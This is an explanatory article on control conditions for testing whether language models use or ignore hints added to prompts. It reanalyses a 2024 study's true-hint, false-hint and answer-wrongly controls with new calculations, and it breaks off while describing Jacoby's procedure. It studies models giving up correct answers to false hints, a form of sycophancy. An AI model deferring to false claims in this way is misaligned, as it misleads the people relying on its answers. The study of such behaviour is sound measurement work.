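# Control conditions for testing whether a language model uses or ignores information added to its prompt

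## Why an unchanged answer can mean two things

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text, called the prompt. Besides a question, a prompt often contains other information, such as a retrieved document, a remark about what an expert believes, or the user's own guess. To test how this information affects the answers, researchers often add a claim they know is false and ask the question again. *Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) uses this method on a school science question about why magnets stick to a refrigerator door. Option B, that the door contains iron, is correct. Option A says only that the door is smooth. Below the options, the prompt adds the line "(hint: the correct answer is A)". A model might still answer B.

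If the model still answers B after a line favouring A is added, the line may have had no effect, and the model would have answered B with any text in that place. Or the model may have processed the line as a claim in favour of A, but what it had learned about magnets and iron had a stronger effect on the answer. ("Weighing" a hint refers to this second case and doesn't imply deliberation.) The difference matters because a model unaffected by added text is immune to false hints but also can't use a correct document. Control conditions are further versions of the prompt that help distinguish the two cases.

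A cue is a short piece of added information that points to one option. It is a true hint if it names the correct option and a false hint if it names a wrong one.

### Shifts below the threshold

A hint can also weaken an answer without replacing it. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) treat a changed answer as the crossing of a threshold. They compute the margin between a true answer *a* and a false answer *b*, S = log P(a) − log P(b), without pressure (S₀) and with it (Sₜ). The answer flips only if the drop in the margin, S₀ − Sₜ, is larger than S₀.

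In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a hint can push a model toward an answer. They ran three small reasoning models hundreds of times on each of 800 questions, with and without a hint, and counted how often the models chose each option. Even "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the log-odds of the named option, log(p/(1−p)), by 2 or more on average in two of the models. The other options kept roughly the same proportions relative to one another.

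Suppose a model answers B in 80% of runs, A in 10%, and C and D in 5% each. A push of 2 towards A multiplies the odds of A by about 7.4, which brings A to roughly 45% and B to 49%. B is still the most frequent answer, although its margin over A has dropped from 2.08 to 0.08. If the model had started at 70% for B and 20% for A, the same push would have raised A to about 65%. Anyone who records only the top answer will log "no effect" in the first case and "hint adopted" in the second.

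Such masking occurs in real data. Among base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, De Marez and colleagues found almost no relation between model size and the share of flipped answers. But when they compared the smallest and largest models in a family item by item, the larger model had a stronger preference for the truth under pressure in 81% of comparisons.

### Why the answer does not show what the network ignored

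A language model has no step for skipping part of its prompt, so a hint goes through the same processing as the question. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and other components transform the list at each position. The network uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains the later activity, which leaves the question of how the network represents the hint's information and whether it uses that information.

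A low attention weight does not rule out influence on a model's answer. Each attention head assigns numerical weights to the positions in the text, and each weight sets only how much that head takes from that position. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of putting irrelevant sentences before simple prompts in five open models released between 2019 and 2024. Heads that normally pick out answer-bearing text gave the unrelated sentences little weight, but the score of the right answer still fell. In the paper's running example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the raw score of "Berlin" by 1.1.

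They then stopped all the heads in a middle block of layers from reading the irrelevant text at the final position, and the score rose by at most 0.17. Replacing the output of those heads with their output from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 41 to 90% of the lost score. The text had probably already altered the internal state elsewhere, so the heads could still pick up its effects without reading the text itself.

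### Encoded, used and followed

Added information is *encoded* if it is present in the model's internal state, *used* if it affects the output, and *followed* if it decides the final answer. In the invented example above, the hint that lowered B from 80% to 49% was used but not followed.

A network can encode information without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, a network that adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One internal unit holds i + j, another holds i + j + k, and a third holds k, but the output reads only the unit with the full sum. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe, a simple program that reads information out of a network's internal state, will find the 5 every time, but changing that 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9.

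*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that a network can encode a property incidentally, so detecting the property with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore tests whether the network uses the information by removing it from the internal state and checking whether the output changes. Since any damage might change the output, researchers compare the result with the effect of removing an equal amount of the state at random.

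A model can correctly judge a claim to be false and still not use that judgement when it answers. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models proposed solutions to logic puzzles, some of which broke the rules. Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty solution when it was asked to check them and had room to work, but it adopted all of them when it was asked to solve the puzzles with the same proposals in the prompt. So a model's ability to recognise a hint as false does not explain why its answer stayed the same, because that ability may have had no part in producing the answer.

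### Baseline and controls

The same ambiguity arises in laboratory experiments. Suppose a technician adds a new substance to a dish of bacteria, and the number of colonies stays at the baseline, the count before treatment. The substance may be harmless to bacteria, or something about the procedure may have kept any substance from working. To check the procedure, the technician treats a second dish, the positive control, with a known antibiotic. If the colonies survive there too, the procedure is at fault. A third dish, the negative control, gets plain water. If its colonies die, something other than the new substance is killing them.

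In a hint experiment, the baseline answer is the same model's answer to the same question without the added information. A positive control is a condition in which an effect must appear if the model can use the added information at all. Samsami and colleagues used a true hint together with an order to answer wrongly. A negative control adds nothing relevant, so any change in the answer has a cause other than relevant information. It is usually filler text of similar length that gives no information about the answer. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, used the sentence "This question was selected from an evaluation set."

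Filler can affect a model's answer, as the sentence about computers showed. This is a reason to include it, because its effect gives an estimate of how much a hint might do just by taking up room in the prompt.

### Counting changed answers

Most studies summarise their results in a few rates. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The relative accuracy drop is baseline accuracy minus accuracy with the added text, divided by baseline accuracy. A fall of five percentage points is therefore a 6.25% drop from a baseline of 80%, but an 8.33% drop from a baseline of 60%. The adoption rate is the share of trials in which the model gives the answer stated in the cue.

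Suppose three models each answer 100 questions without hints, and each gets 80 right. For each model, 6 of the 20 wrong answers happen to be the option that that question's false hint will name. The experimenter then adds the hints.

| Invented result | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Right with the false hint | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Relative accuracy drop | 25% | 25% | 0% |
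| Answers that changed | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Adoption rate | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| Adoption among the 80 right at baseline | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

Model P lost 20 right answers, all of them to the hinted option. Model Q lost 30 and gained 10 on questions it had got wrong, so its accuracy matches P's, but only 10 of its losses went to the hinted option. This looks more like general disturbance than deference to the hint. Model R lost 10 right answers to options that the hint did not name and gained 10 others, so its accuracy did not change. R's column does not show whether the hint caused any of these changes, because answers also change from run to run when the prompt stays the same.

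The adoption rate can also mislead, because it includes wrong answers that the model would have given anyway. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore also report adoption only for questions that the model got right at baseline. Across four kinds of false claim, this restriction lowers the rate from 21.4% to 10.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 47.0% to 27.5% for Qwen3-32B. *Lie to Me* (2026) instead counts every change to the hinted option, whether or not the baseline answer was right, and reports averages between 20.2% and 44.6% for twelve models. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

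### Two ways to read a multiple-choice answer

To calculate any of these rates, the experimenter must know which option the model chose. One method is to compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and take the highest. This needs only one pass through the network and reveals shifts in probability too small to change the answer, but it records the answer before the model has written anything. The other method is to let the model write and then look for an option letter in the text.

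*My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models misrepresent their written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored models by both first token and written text on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Gemma-7B scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text, while Mistral-7B scored almost the same either way (53.2% and 53.6%). These models are long out of date, and the gap may be larger or smaller in a current one, so researchers have to measure it for the model they are testing.

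Extracting a model's answer from its written response can give a wrong or incomplete result. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, checked his extraction rules against the responses and found that one rule returned the option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses that could be judged. This mistake would be especially harmful in a hint experiment, because a response that argues against the hinted option has to mention it, and a careless rule would count that rejection as adoption. Some responses contain no usable letter, including 11.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses under the false claims that Ravikiran and Vohra tested. A written answer also doesn't show how probable each option was. To estimate those probabilities, Guo and colleagues had to sample up to 500 responses per question and condition, which is why they kept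 to models of two to four billion parameters.

### When the answer does change

Conversely, a changed answer does not prove that the content of the added text caused the change. A hint that ends in "A" also puts that letter close to where the answer goes. Kukreja and colleagues identified attention heads that copy earlier words to the final position whether or not the words are relevant, and some of this copying persisted after they removed the repeated pattern that normally triggers it. A network with such heads could become more likely to answer A without processing the hint as a claim.

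De Marez and colleagues found that social framing alone has very little effect. Prompts that added only social detail, such as a user who claims to be a professor, flipped fewer than 1% of answers, whereas prompts that endorsed a wrong answer flipped between 17% and 55%, depending on the wording. But only the endorsements pointed to a particular wrong answer, so the flips could still come from copying it.

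Kawada and Kellis came closer to separating the two by keeping a proposed number at the same place in the sentence but attributing it to an unrelated problem. In a Llama model, this change reduced acceptance of the number from 85.7% to 33.1% over 133 items, so more than half of the adoption depended on the text presenting the number as an answer to the problem at hand. The remaining 33.1% may reflect copying, or answers that the model would have reached unaided. In a Qwen model, however, the number gained more support inside the network when the text attributed it to another problem than when the text proposed it as the answer.

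## The true hint and the order to answer wrongly: one experiment in full

The question about refrigerator magnets comes from an experiment that Samsami and colleagues published in December 2024. They took a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, added false hints to multiple-choice questions, and concluded that the larger models kept more of their correct answers. But the larger models might have paid less attention to anything added to a question. To rule this out, the researchers also gave the models true hints and an avoidance instruction, which tells a model to give any answer except the correct one. A model might also keep its correct answer because it had memorised the question during training, so the researchers tested how well the models answered with the question removed.

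All eight models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The design is still worth studying because it tests the same models on the same questions with a true hint, a false hint and an avoidance instruction.

### Models, questions and scoring

The families were Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network), Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion), Microsoft's Phi-3 (Mini and Medium) and the company Mistral's models (Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B). All eight models had been trained to follow instructions. Comparisons within a family should isolate the effect of size. The Mistral pair does this poorly because the two models also differ in design, with Mixtral sending each token through only some of its parts.

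The questions came from ten public test sets. MMLU covers general knowledge, ARC and SciQ cover science, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. The other five test everyday reasoning (CommonSenseQA, PIQA and HellaSwag), mathematics (MathQA) and logic (LogiQA2). Every prompt had the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", in that order.

The experimenters read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the models wrote no reasoning in the main experiment. The published tables contain only accuracies, not the probabilities or adoption rates.

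### The false hint

The false hint was a single bracketed line just above "Answer:". The two Llama models scored as follows on three of the ten test sets.

| Accuracy | MMLU, 8B | MMLU, 70B | GPQA, 8B | GPQA, 70B | ARC, 8B | ARC, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| False hint | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| True hint | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
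| Avoidance instruction | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Options without the question | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

With the false hint, the 8B model lost 79% of its accuracy on MMLU and the 70B model lost 29%. The larger model in every family also lost a smaller share of its accuracy when averaged over all ten test sets, so the main claim holds on average. Samsami and colleagues go further and call the effect consistent within each family. In their appendix, the larger model has the smaller relative accuracy drop in 32 of 40 same-test comparisons with a smaller model, sometimes by less than the rounding error. On LogiQA2 the effect is reversed in all four families. For example, Gemma 9B's accuracy fell from 0.52 to 0.04, while Gemma 2B's fell from 0.36 to 0.09. On MathQA, Llama 70B fell from 0.40 to 0.00 and Llama 8B only from 0.29 to 0.06.

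On GPQA no model of any size scored above 0.04 with a false hint. Blind guessing among four options would score about 0.25, so the hint drew the models away from the correct option almost every time. Llama 70B dropped from 0.42 to 0.03 on GPQA but still scored 0.58 on MMLU with the same kind of line in the same place, so a general insensitivity to hints can't explain its resistance on MMLU. The resistance more probably depends on how strongly the model favours its own answer. A simple model fitted to the scores can test whether a hint of constant strength would produce both results. We can learn little about the effect of size from GPQA, though, because the baselines there run from 0.24 to 0.42, and many of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses that even a weak hint would change.

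The appendix also includes a few written answers from the two Llama models. One question asks for the value of the Python expression x << 3 when x is 1. The answer is 8 (option C), but the false hint gave option B, which was 3. The 70B model corrected the hint and then worked out 8. The 8B model described the operation correctly but calculated 4, which was not an option, and chose B. Samsami and colleagues believe that both models had the knowledge they needed and that the smaller one gave in to the hint. But the 8B model got the calculation wrong, so it might have chosen a wrong option even without the hint.

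The other example does include answers without a hint. In those, both models gave the right running time for Heapsort, a sorting algorithm. Only the 8B model changed its answer when the prompt claimed that one fast step dominates the total. This example is also flawed, because the 70B model's answer without the hint includes the phrase "as mentioned in the hint", although the printed prompt contains no hint.

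### The true hint

The true hint is a bracketed line with the same position, length and wording as the false hint. Only the letter differs, so no other control in the study matches the false hint as closely. With the true hint, all eight models scored at least 0.98 on MMLU, and 72 of the 80 scores across the ten test sets were 0.95 or higher. If the larger models had ignored such lines, their scores would have stayed near the baseline.

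Samsami and colleagues describe this as near-perfect accuracy on every benchmark, which slightly overstates the results. Llama 8B reached only 0.87 on both LogiQA2 and MathQA, and Phi Medium only 0.81 on MathQA. Phi Medium's results deserved more attention. On MathQA, the smaller Phi Mini scored 0.98 with the true hint and 0.02 with the false one, while Phi Medium scored 0.81 and 0.10. On HellaSwag, Mini scored 1.00 and 0.09, and Medium 0.95 and 0.28. In both cases the larger model seems to have followed both true and false hints less often, as it would if it gave hints less weight in general. In the other 38 pairings, the larger model's accuracy with a true hint is at most 0.03 below the smaller one's.

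The near-perfect scores show that the models could take a letter from that line and answer with it, but they are much weaker evidence about the questions on which a model resisted a false hint. Llama 70B already got 82% of MMLU right, and on those questions a true hint names the option the model would have chosen anyway. The rise to 0.99 comes from the remaining 18%, where following the hint didn't require the model to abandon a correct answer. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) similarly found that correct hints raised accuracy most where the baseline was low in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two older commercial models.

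### The avoidance instruction

The prompt opens with the avoidance instruction, which tells the model that the aim is to give a wrong answer. It includes the example that if the correct answer is B, the model should choose A, C or D. The question and options follow, without any hint. A model that complies gets a low score. On MMLU, Llama 8B's score fell from 0.68 to 0.43 and Llama 70B's from 0.82 to 0.18.

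Even a model that fully obeyed the order to answer wrongly would not score zero, because it can only avoid the option it favours as correct, and that option is sometimes wrong. If Llama 70B always picked at random among the three options other than its baseline answer, it would miss the 82% of questions it had answered correctly and get a third of the other 18% right, for a floor of 0.06. The same calculation gives 0.11 for Llama 8B. Llama 70B came much closer to its floor than Llama 8B did, so knowing more answers does not by itself explain its lower score.

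The floor also makes the relative accuracy drop understate compliance on hard questions. Llama 70B's accuracy fell by only 45% on GPQA, against 78% on MMLU. But its floor on GPQA is about 0.19, and by an estimate that accounts for the floor, the model complied about five times in six on both test sets.

Samsami and colleagues report that accuracy fell meaningfully in all models and that larger models generally complied better, with Gemma as an outlier. The averages below come from the rounded scores in their appendix. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

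| Average relative accuracy drop | False hint, smaller model | False hint, larger model | Avoidance instruction, smaller model | Avoidance instruction, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 74% | 54% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemma | 86% | 70% | 17% | −7% |
| Phi | 62% | 49% | 68% | 76% |
| Mistral | 73% | 63% | 52% | 60% |

Gemma 9B is an exception to the first half of that summary. Its accuracy rose on seven of the ten test sets after the instruction to answer wrongly, by as much as 11.7 percentage points on ARC. The experimenters point out that Gemma had the lowest baseline accuracy on most of the test sets, and a model that rarely identifies the correct answer can't reliably avoid it. That doesn't explain the result on SciQ, where Gemma 9B's accuracy fell only from 0.93 at baseline to 0.90 under the instruction.

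The other families have exceptions as well. On ARC, Llama 70B's score fell from 0.91 to 0.66 under the instruction, a drop of 24.9 points, while Llama 8B's fell from 0.81 to 0.44, a drop of 37.3 points. The larger Llama also had the smaller relative drop on CommonSenseQA. In the Mistral pair, the larger model complied clearly better on only five of the ten test sets.

These exceptions matter because if larger models resisted false hints by ignoring added text, they should also be worse at following an added instruction. Gemma fits this prediction because the 9B model resisted false hints better than the 2B model and complied less with the instruction. Llama also fits it on ARC. In these cases, the results with the true hint are the evidence against ignoring. Gemma 9B scored at least 0.97 with that hint on every test set, and Llama 70B scored 1.00 on ARC. The avoidance instruction provides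 further evidence that the larger models did not ignore added text for Phi and for Llama on most test sets, but not for Gemma.

Compliance can't explain the rises in accuracy. Mistral 7B went from 0.43 to 0.65 on TruthfulQA when the prompt told it to answer wrongly. A model that believes a popular misconception might answer correctly when it tries to answer wrongly. But Mistral 7B got only 57% of the questions wrong at baseline, so avoiding all its baseline answers would have given it an accuracy of at most 0.57. The extra sentences must have changed its answers in some other way. The experiment has no filler condition to show whether added text alone had this effect.

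The instruction also differs from the false hint in its position and in what it requires of the model. The hint comes after the options, right before the model's answer, while the instruction comes at the top. A model can follow the hint by copying the letter it supplies, but to follow the instruction, it has to identify the correct option and then choose a different one.

The two also differ in kind, because a hint is a claim, which may be true or false, and an instruction is a request. A model could reliably follow requests and ignore bracketed claims, or the reverse, and the appendix has a case of each. On SciQ, the instruction cut Phi Mini's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.01, while the false hint cut it only to 0.90. On LogiQA2, the instruction left Gemma 9B's accuracy at 0.52, but the false hint cut it to 0.04. So a model's response to the instruction is a poor guide to whether it would use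 a hint.

In the one prompt that Samsami and colleagues print, the example inside the instruction calls B the correct answer, and B is also the correct answer to the magnet question. They do not state whether the example's letters stay fixed or change with each question. If they change, the instruction contains a true hint, and a model could comply without knowing anything about magnets.

### Removing the question

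The last control tests for memorisation. Public test questions often end up in training data, and a model that has seen a question with its answer may keep giving that answer for this reason alone. The experimenters therefore deleted the question and left only the options. On MMLU, Gemma 2B scored 0.25, the same as guessing, and the other seven models scored between 0.29 and 0.45.

A score above chance could mean that the models had memorised which answer goes with which set of options, or that the options themselves reveal the answer, for instance because only one of them is a true statement. In some of the other test sets, the options reveal a great deal. On SciQ the models scored between 0.68 and 0.87 without seeing the question, and on HellaSwag Llama 70B did slightly better without it (0.69) than with it (0.66).

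To separate memorisation from leakage, Samsami and colleagues compared two further models. DCLM-7B is an open model whose training data, they say, is guaranteed to contain no MMLU questions. The other was a copy of Llama 8B that they overfitted by training it on the MMLU test questions for 50 passes, so that it would memorise them. They then deleted progressively more of each question. The accuracy of both models declined in a similar way, and both were still above chance when nothing of the question remained. If memorisation explained the scores, the overfitted model should have stayed accurate to the end, and DCLM-7B should have dropped to chance (0.25).

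DCLM-7B can't have memorised the answers, so its score shows that the options alone carry information. Above-chance scores in the other models therefore neither prove memorisation nor rule it out. A model that has learned to link a question to its answer may need the question to recall the answer, so deleting the question could hide memorisation. Samsami and colleagues concede that they can't entirely rule out that memorisation contributed.

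A larger gap is that this experiment never adds the false hint. It tests whether memorisation helps a model answer without the question, but the disputed claim is that memorisation helps a model resist a hint. The experimenters could have tested that claim directly by giving the overfitted Llama the same false hints that had cut its MMLU accuracy from 0.68 to 0.14 before the extra training. A much higher score than 0.14 would have shown that memorised answers alone can produce resistance, and a score still near 0.14 would have counted strongly against that explanation. Without this test, it remains possible that Llama 70B resisted more hints than Llama 8B partly because it had memorised more of MMLU.

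### Other evidence on size

The study appears not to have been revised since its first version, and Chandar Lab's list of the first author's work, *Publications d'Mohammad Reza Samsami*, includes it under preprints. No one seems to have repeated the whole set of controls, but several other studies are relevant to the claim about size.

*An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception* (2024) came out seven months before Samsami and colleagues reported what they believed was the first empirical evidence of a link between a model's capacity and its resistance to misinformation. It tested Llama 2 models of three sizes and GPT-3.5 on MMLU questions, using prompts that contained explanations these same models had written in defence of wrong answers. The more capable models were only slightly better at resisting these explanations. A full argument for a wrong answer may be harder to resist than a bare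 letter, so the two results can both be right, but the earlier one makes a large benefit from size look less general.

Among reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the benefit of size is again modest. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), larger models in a family kept their first answer more often when given a misleading cue, but the share of answers that switched to the cued option fell only from about 27% to 20%. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures whether models filter out untrustworthy material in their prompts, found that larger and more capable models did not necessarily do better than smaller ones.

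*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether larger models ignore added text. It tested two families of older open models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, by putting a short text before an unfinished factual sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". A false statement, for example that the capital is Munich, raised the raw score of the false answer by an average of 9.69 in the smallest Cerebras model (111 million parameters) and 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). An unrelated word had more effect in larger models, raising its own score by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. Pythia showed the same two trends.

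If larger models took less from the prompt, both effects should have shrunk. This result is better evidence against the ignoring explanation than the avoidance instruction is, although it comes from models much weaker than Llama 70B. It also makes the true hint a weaker control. If copying grows stronger with size, a large model might score 0.99 with a true hint partly because it copies the correct letter, which appears just before its answer.

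## What true and false hints can and cannot separate

Samsami and colleagues take the larger models' near-perfect scores with a true hint as evidence that these models did not resist false hints by ignoring them. Whether this follows depends on whether a model that ignores hints would do so at the same rate on every question or only on questions where it already strongly favours one option. A uniform rate is easy to test because it implies a fixed relationship between a model's accuracy without a hint, with a true hint and with a false hint, all of which the paper reports for every model. The paper doesn't include this test, so all the fitted values below are new calculations from its rounded scores, mainly those of the two Llama models on MMLU.

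### Copying at a uniform rate

Suppose a model copies the hint on a share *g* of the questions, whatever they ask, and answers the rest as if the hint were absent. Call its baseline accuracy *a*. With a true hint, the copied answers are all right and the others are right at the baseline rate. With a false hint, the copied answers are all wrong. The accuracy with a true hint, T, and the accuracy with a false hint, F, are then:

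T = g + (1 − g)a

F = (1 − g)a

The baseline, a, and F determine g, and F and g together predict T. For Llama 70B, a is 0.82 and F is 0.58, so 1 − g is 0.58/0.82, or 0.71, and g is 0.29. The predicted T is 0.58 + 0.29 = 0.87, but the model scored 0.99. Rounding changes the prediction by less than 0.01, and MMLU has too many questions for chance to produce a gap of 0.12. For Llama 8B, g is 0.79 and the predicted T is 0.93, but the model scored 1.00. The other six models also did better on MMLU with a true hint than their false-hint scores predict.

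On MMLU, we can reject the idea that a model ignores a fixed share of hints. If Llama 70B had kept its correct answers by ignoring 71% of the hint lines, it would also have ignored 71% of the true ones, and its score with true hints would have differed from the one observed.

This reasoning does not rule out a uniform rate of ignoring hints for every model and test set. Phi Medium scored 0.34 on MathQA without a hint and 0.10 with a false one, which gives a g of 0.71 and a predicted T of 0.81. Its actual score with a true hint was also 0.81, which is consistent with a uniform rate.

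### The ceiling of the true hint

A true hint can raise Llama 70B's MMLU score only through the 18% of questions that the model gets wrong unaided.

We can use the three accuracies to sort the questions into four groups if we assume that a hint never makes the model switch away from the option the hint names, and that a false hint never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| Share of questions | Llama 8B, MMLU | Llama 70B, MMLU | Llama 70B, GPQA |
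|---|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline and with a false hint | 14% | 58% | 3% |
| Right at baseline, wrong with a false hint | 54% | 24% | 39% |
| Wrong at baseline, right with a true hint | 32% | 17% | 58% |
| Wrong even with a true hint | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Without a hint, Llama 70B got 18% of MMLU questions wrong and 82% right. It followed the true hint on about 94% of the questions it had got wrong (17 of the 18 percentage points) and the false hint on 29% of those it had got right (24 of the 82). These rates come from separate sets of questions, so the 94% is very little evidence of how the model treated the hint on questions where it resisted it. Uniform copying is the special case in which the two rates are equal.

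The higher a model's score without a hint, the less a true hint can raise it. Both Llama models score 0.97 on SciQ without a hint and 1.00 with a true one, so the true hint makes them look identical. But a false hint lowers the smaller model's score by 18 points and the larger one's by 4.

### Copying only when unsure

A model could also ignore hints selectively. Suppose it ignores the hint on questions where it gives one option a much higher probability than any other, and copies the hint on the rest. If it answers all the questions in the first group correctly, T is 1 and F is the share of questions in that group.

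The Llama scores fit this model easily. Llama 70B would be sure of its answers to 59% of MMLU questions, made up of the 58% it answered correctly despite a false hint and the 1% it answered wrongly despite a true one. Llama 8B would be sure on 14%. Unsure answers could still be better than blind guesses. At baseline, Llama 70B would get 59% of its unsure questions right (24 of the remaining 41 percentage points), and Llama 8B would get 63% of its own right.

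This is a serious problem for the inference from the true hint. A model of this kind scores nearly 1.00 with true hints, yet it ignored the hint on every question where it resisted a false one. The control was supposed to rule out ignored hints, but a true hint can't reveal them on those questions.

### Weighing

Suppose the hint always affects the model by multiplying the probability of the option it names by a fixed factor. The model then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 and answers with the most probable option.

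Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct option, 0.02 to the option in a false hint and 0.03 to the rest. If the hint multiplies the hinted option's value by ten, the three values become 0.95, 0.20 and 0.03. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the correct option about 0.81 and the hinted one 0.17. The answer hasn't changed, although the hinted option is now more than eight times as probable as before. If the model had started at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the same hint would have raised the hinted option to 0.81 and changed the answer.

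Multiplying the odds of the named option by ten adds 2.3 to its log-odds, close to the average shift that Guo and colleagues measured in two small reasoning models. A factor of ten also suggests a natural interpretation of the four groups in the table. Going by the probabilities without a hint, Llama 70B would resist the false hint when the correct option is more than ten times as probable as the hinted one, and a true hint would fail only when a wrong option is more than ten times as probable as the correct one.

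Weighing and copying when unsure can therefore produce exactly the same accuracies. They differ in the probabilities. For the question that starts at 0.95, the three models predict:

| Probability of the correct option | No hint | True hint | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform copying (g = 0.29) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Copying only when unsure | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Weighing (factor of ten) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

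For uniform copying, the probabilities are shares of repeated runs in which the model copies at random. Recording probabilities also avoids the ceiling, because a true hint can raise the probability of an answer that was already right. Samsami and colleagues could have made this comparison from the option probabilities they used for scoring. Varying the hint's stated reliability can also separate the models. A model that weighs hints will abandon a sure answer if the hint is persuasive enough, whereas a model that ignores hints when sure will keep it.

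Even a clear shift in probability could come from the language model mechanically copying the hinted letter, which is equally possible with true and false hints. "Weighing" here is a rule for combining numbers, and several mechanisms could implement it.

### One hint strength for easy and hard questions

Under weighing, a hint of constant strength could explain why Llama 70B resisted so many more false hints on MMLU than on GPQA.

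A rough estimate of the false hint's push starts from each question's margin, which is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of its strongest rival. The push is the amount by which the hint lowers that margin. The estimate assumes that margins follow a bell curve within each test set and that the hint always names the strongest rival. Baseline accuracy is then the share of questions with a margin above zero, and accuracy with the false hint is the share with a margin larger than the push. For Llama 70B, this gives a push of 0.71 standard deviations of the margins on MMLU and 1.68 on GPQA. A single push would produce both results if the standard deviation on GPQA were a little over 40% of that on MMLU.

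That seems plausible for graduate-level questions on which the model has only slight preferences, but checking it requires the option probabilities. The bell curve also predicts true-hint scores that are too low. On MMLU it predicts 0.95, which is closer to the actual 0.99 than the 0.87 from uniform copying. On GPQA, where the model scored 1.00, it predicts 0.93, which is further off than the 0.96 from uniform copying.

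One likely reason for the shortfall is the assumption that a false hint names the strongest rival. A hint that names a weaker option has a wider gap to close, so it would take a stronger push to cause the same number of lost answers. With that stronger push, a true hint would also correct more errors, which would bring the predictions closer to the actual scores.

### How often the models obeyed the order to answer wrongly

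The avoidance instruction doesn't have the ceiling problem because a model that follows it gives up answers it would have got right. But the drop in accuracy still understates how often a model follows the instruction on questions it can't answer.

To correct for this, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses at random on the others. Its baseline accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so:

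k = (a − 0.25)/0.75

Telling the model to answer wrongly doesn't change its average accuracy on questions where it guesses, because a random choice is right a quarter of the time either way. If the model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and follows the instruction on a share *o* of all questions, its accuracy falls by k × o. Dividing the observed drop by k gives an estimate of o.

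On MMLU, Llama 70B has a k of 0.76 and its accuracy fell by 0.64, so it obeyed on about 0.84 of the questions. Llama 8B has a k of 0.57 and its accuracy fell by 0.25, so it obeyed on about 0.44 of them.

The guessing assumption can't be exactly right, because a model may rule out two options and be uncertain between the others, or firmly favour a common misconception. We can instead make the weaker assumption that a model obeys by avoiding its baseline answer, and does so equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. We still don't know how often the new answer is correct when the baseline answer was wrong. If it is correct a third of the time, as with a random choice among the other three options, the formula is the same as before.

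If that unknown share can take any value from 0 to 1, the range is 0.78 to 1.00 for Llama 70B and 0.37 to 0.69 for Llama 8B. The ranges don't overlap, so Llama 70B still obeyed more often on MMLU under this weaker assumption.

GPQA is much less informative because Llama 70B has a k of only 0.23 there, so it has few known answers to avoid. The estimates are 0.84 for Llama 70B and 0.68 for Llama 8B, but a change of one percentage point in accuracy shifts them by 4.4 and 6.8 points respectively. With only 448 GPQA questions in this experiment, chance alone typically moves a score by about two points, so the difference between the two models could easily be noise. Gemma 2B scored 0.24 at baseline, slightly worse than guessing, so by this measure it had no known answers to avoid.

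Llama 70B usually follows instructions on MMLU, which is evidence that it doesn't ignore everything researchers add to a question. It may still copy hints when unsure, since a model's ability to follow instructions doesn't show how it uses hints.

### Jacoby's process-dissociation procedure

In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced the process-dissociation procedure, which estimates two separate influences on a single response by comparing a condition in which they work together with one in which they conflict. Its equations have the same form as those for T and F.

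Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes Jacoby's third experiment. Participants read some words and worked out others from anagrams. They then heard another set of words and repeated each aloud. In the inclusion test, they had to call a word "old" if it had appeared anywhere in the experiment. In the exclusion test, they had to call it "old" only if they had heard it.

A participant may call a word "old" through recollection, which is remembering the occasion on which they met it, or through familiarity, which is a feeling of having met it before. If the participant had read the word, both processes favour "old" in the inclusion test. In the exclusion test, familiarity still favours "old", but someone who recollects reading the word will answer "new".

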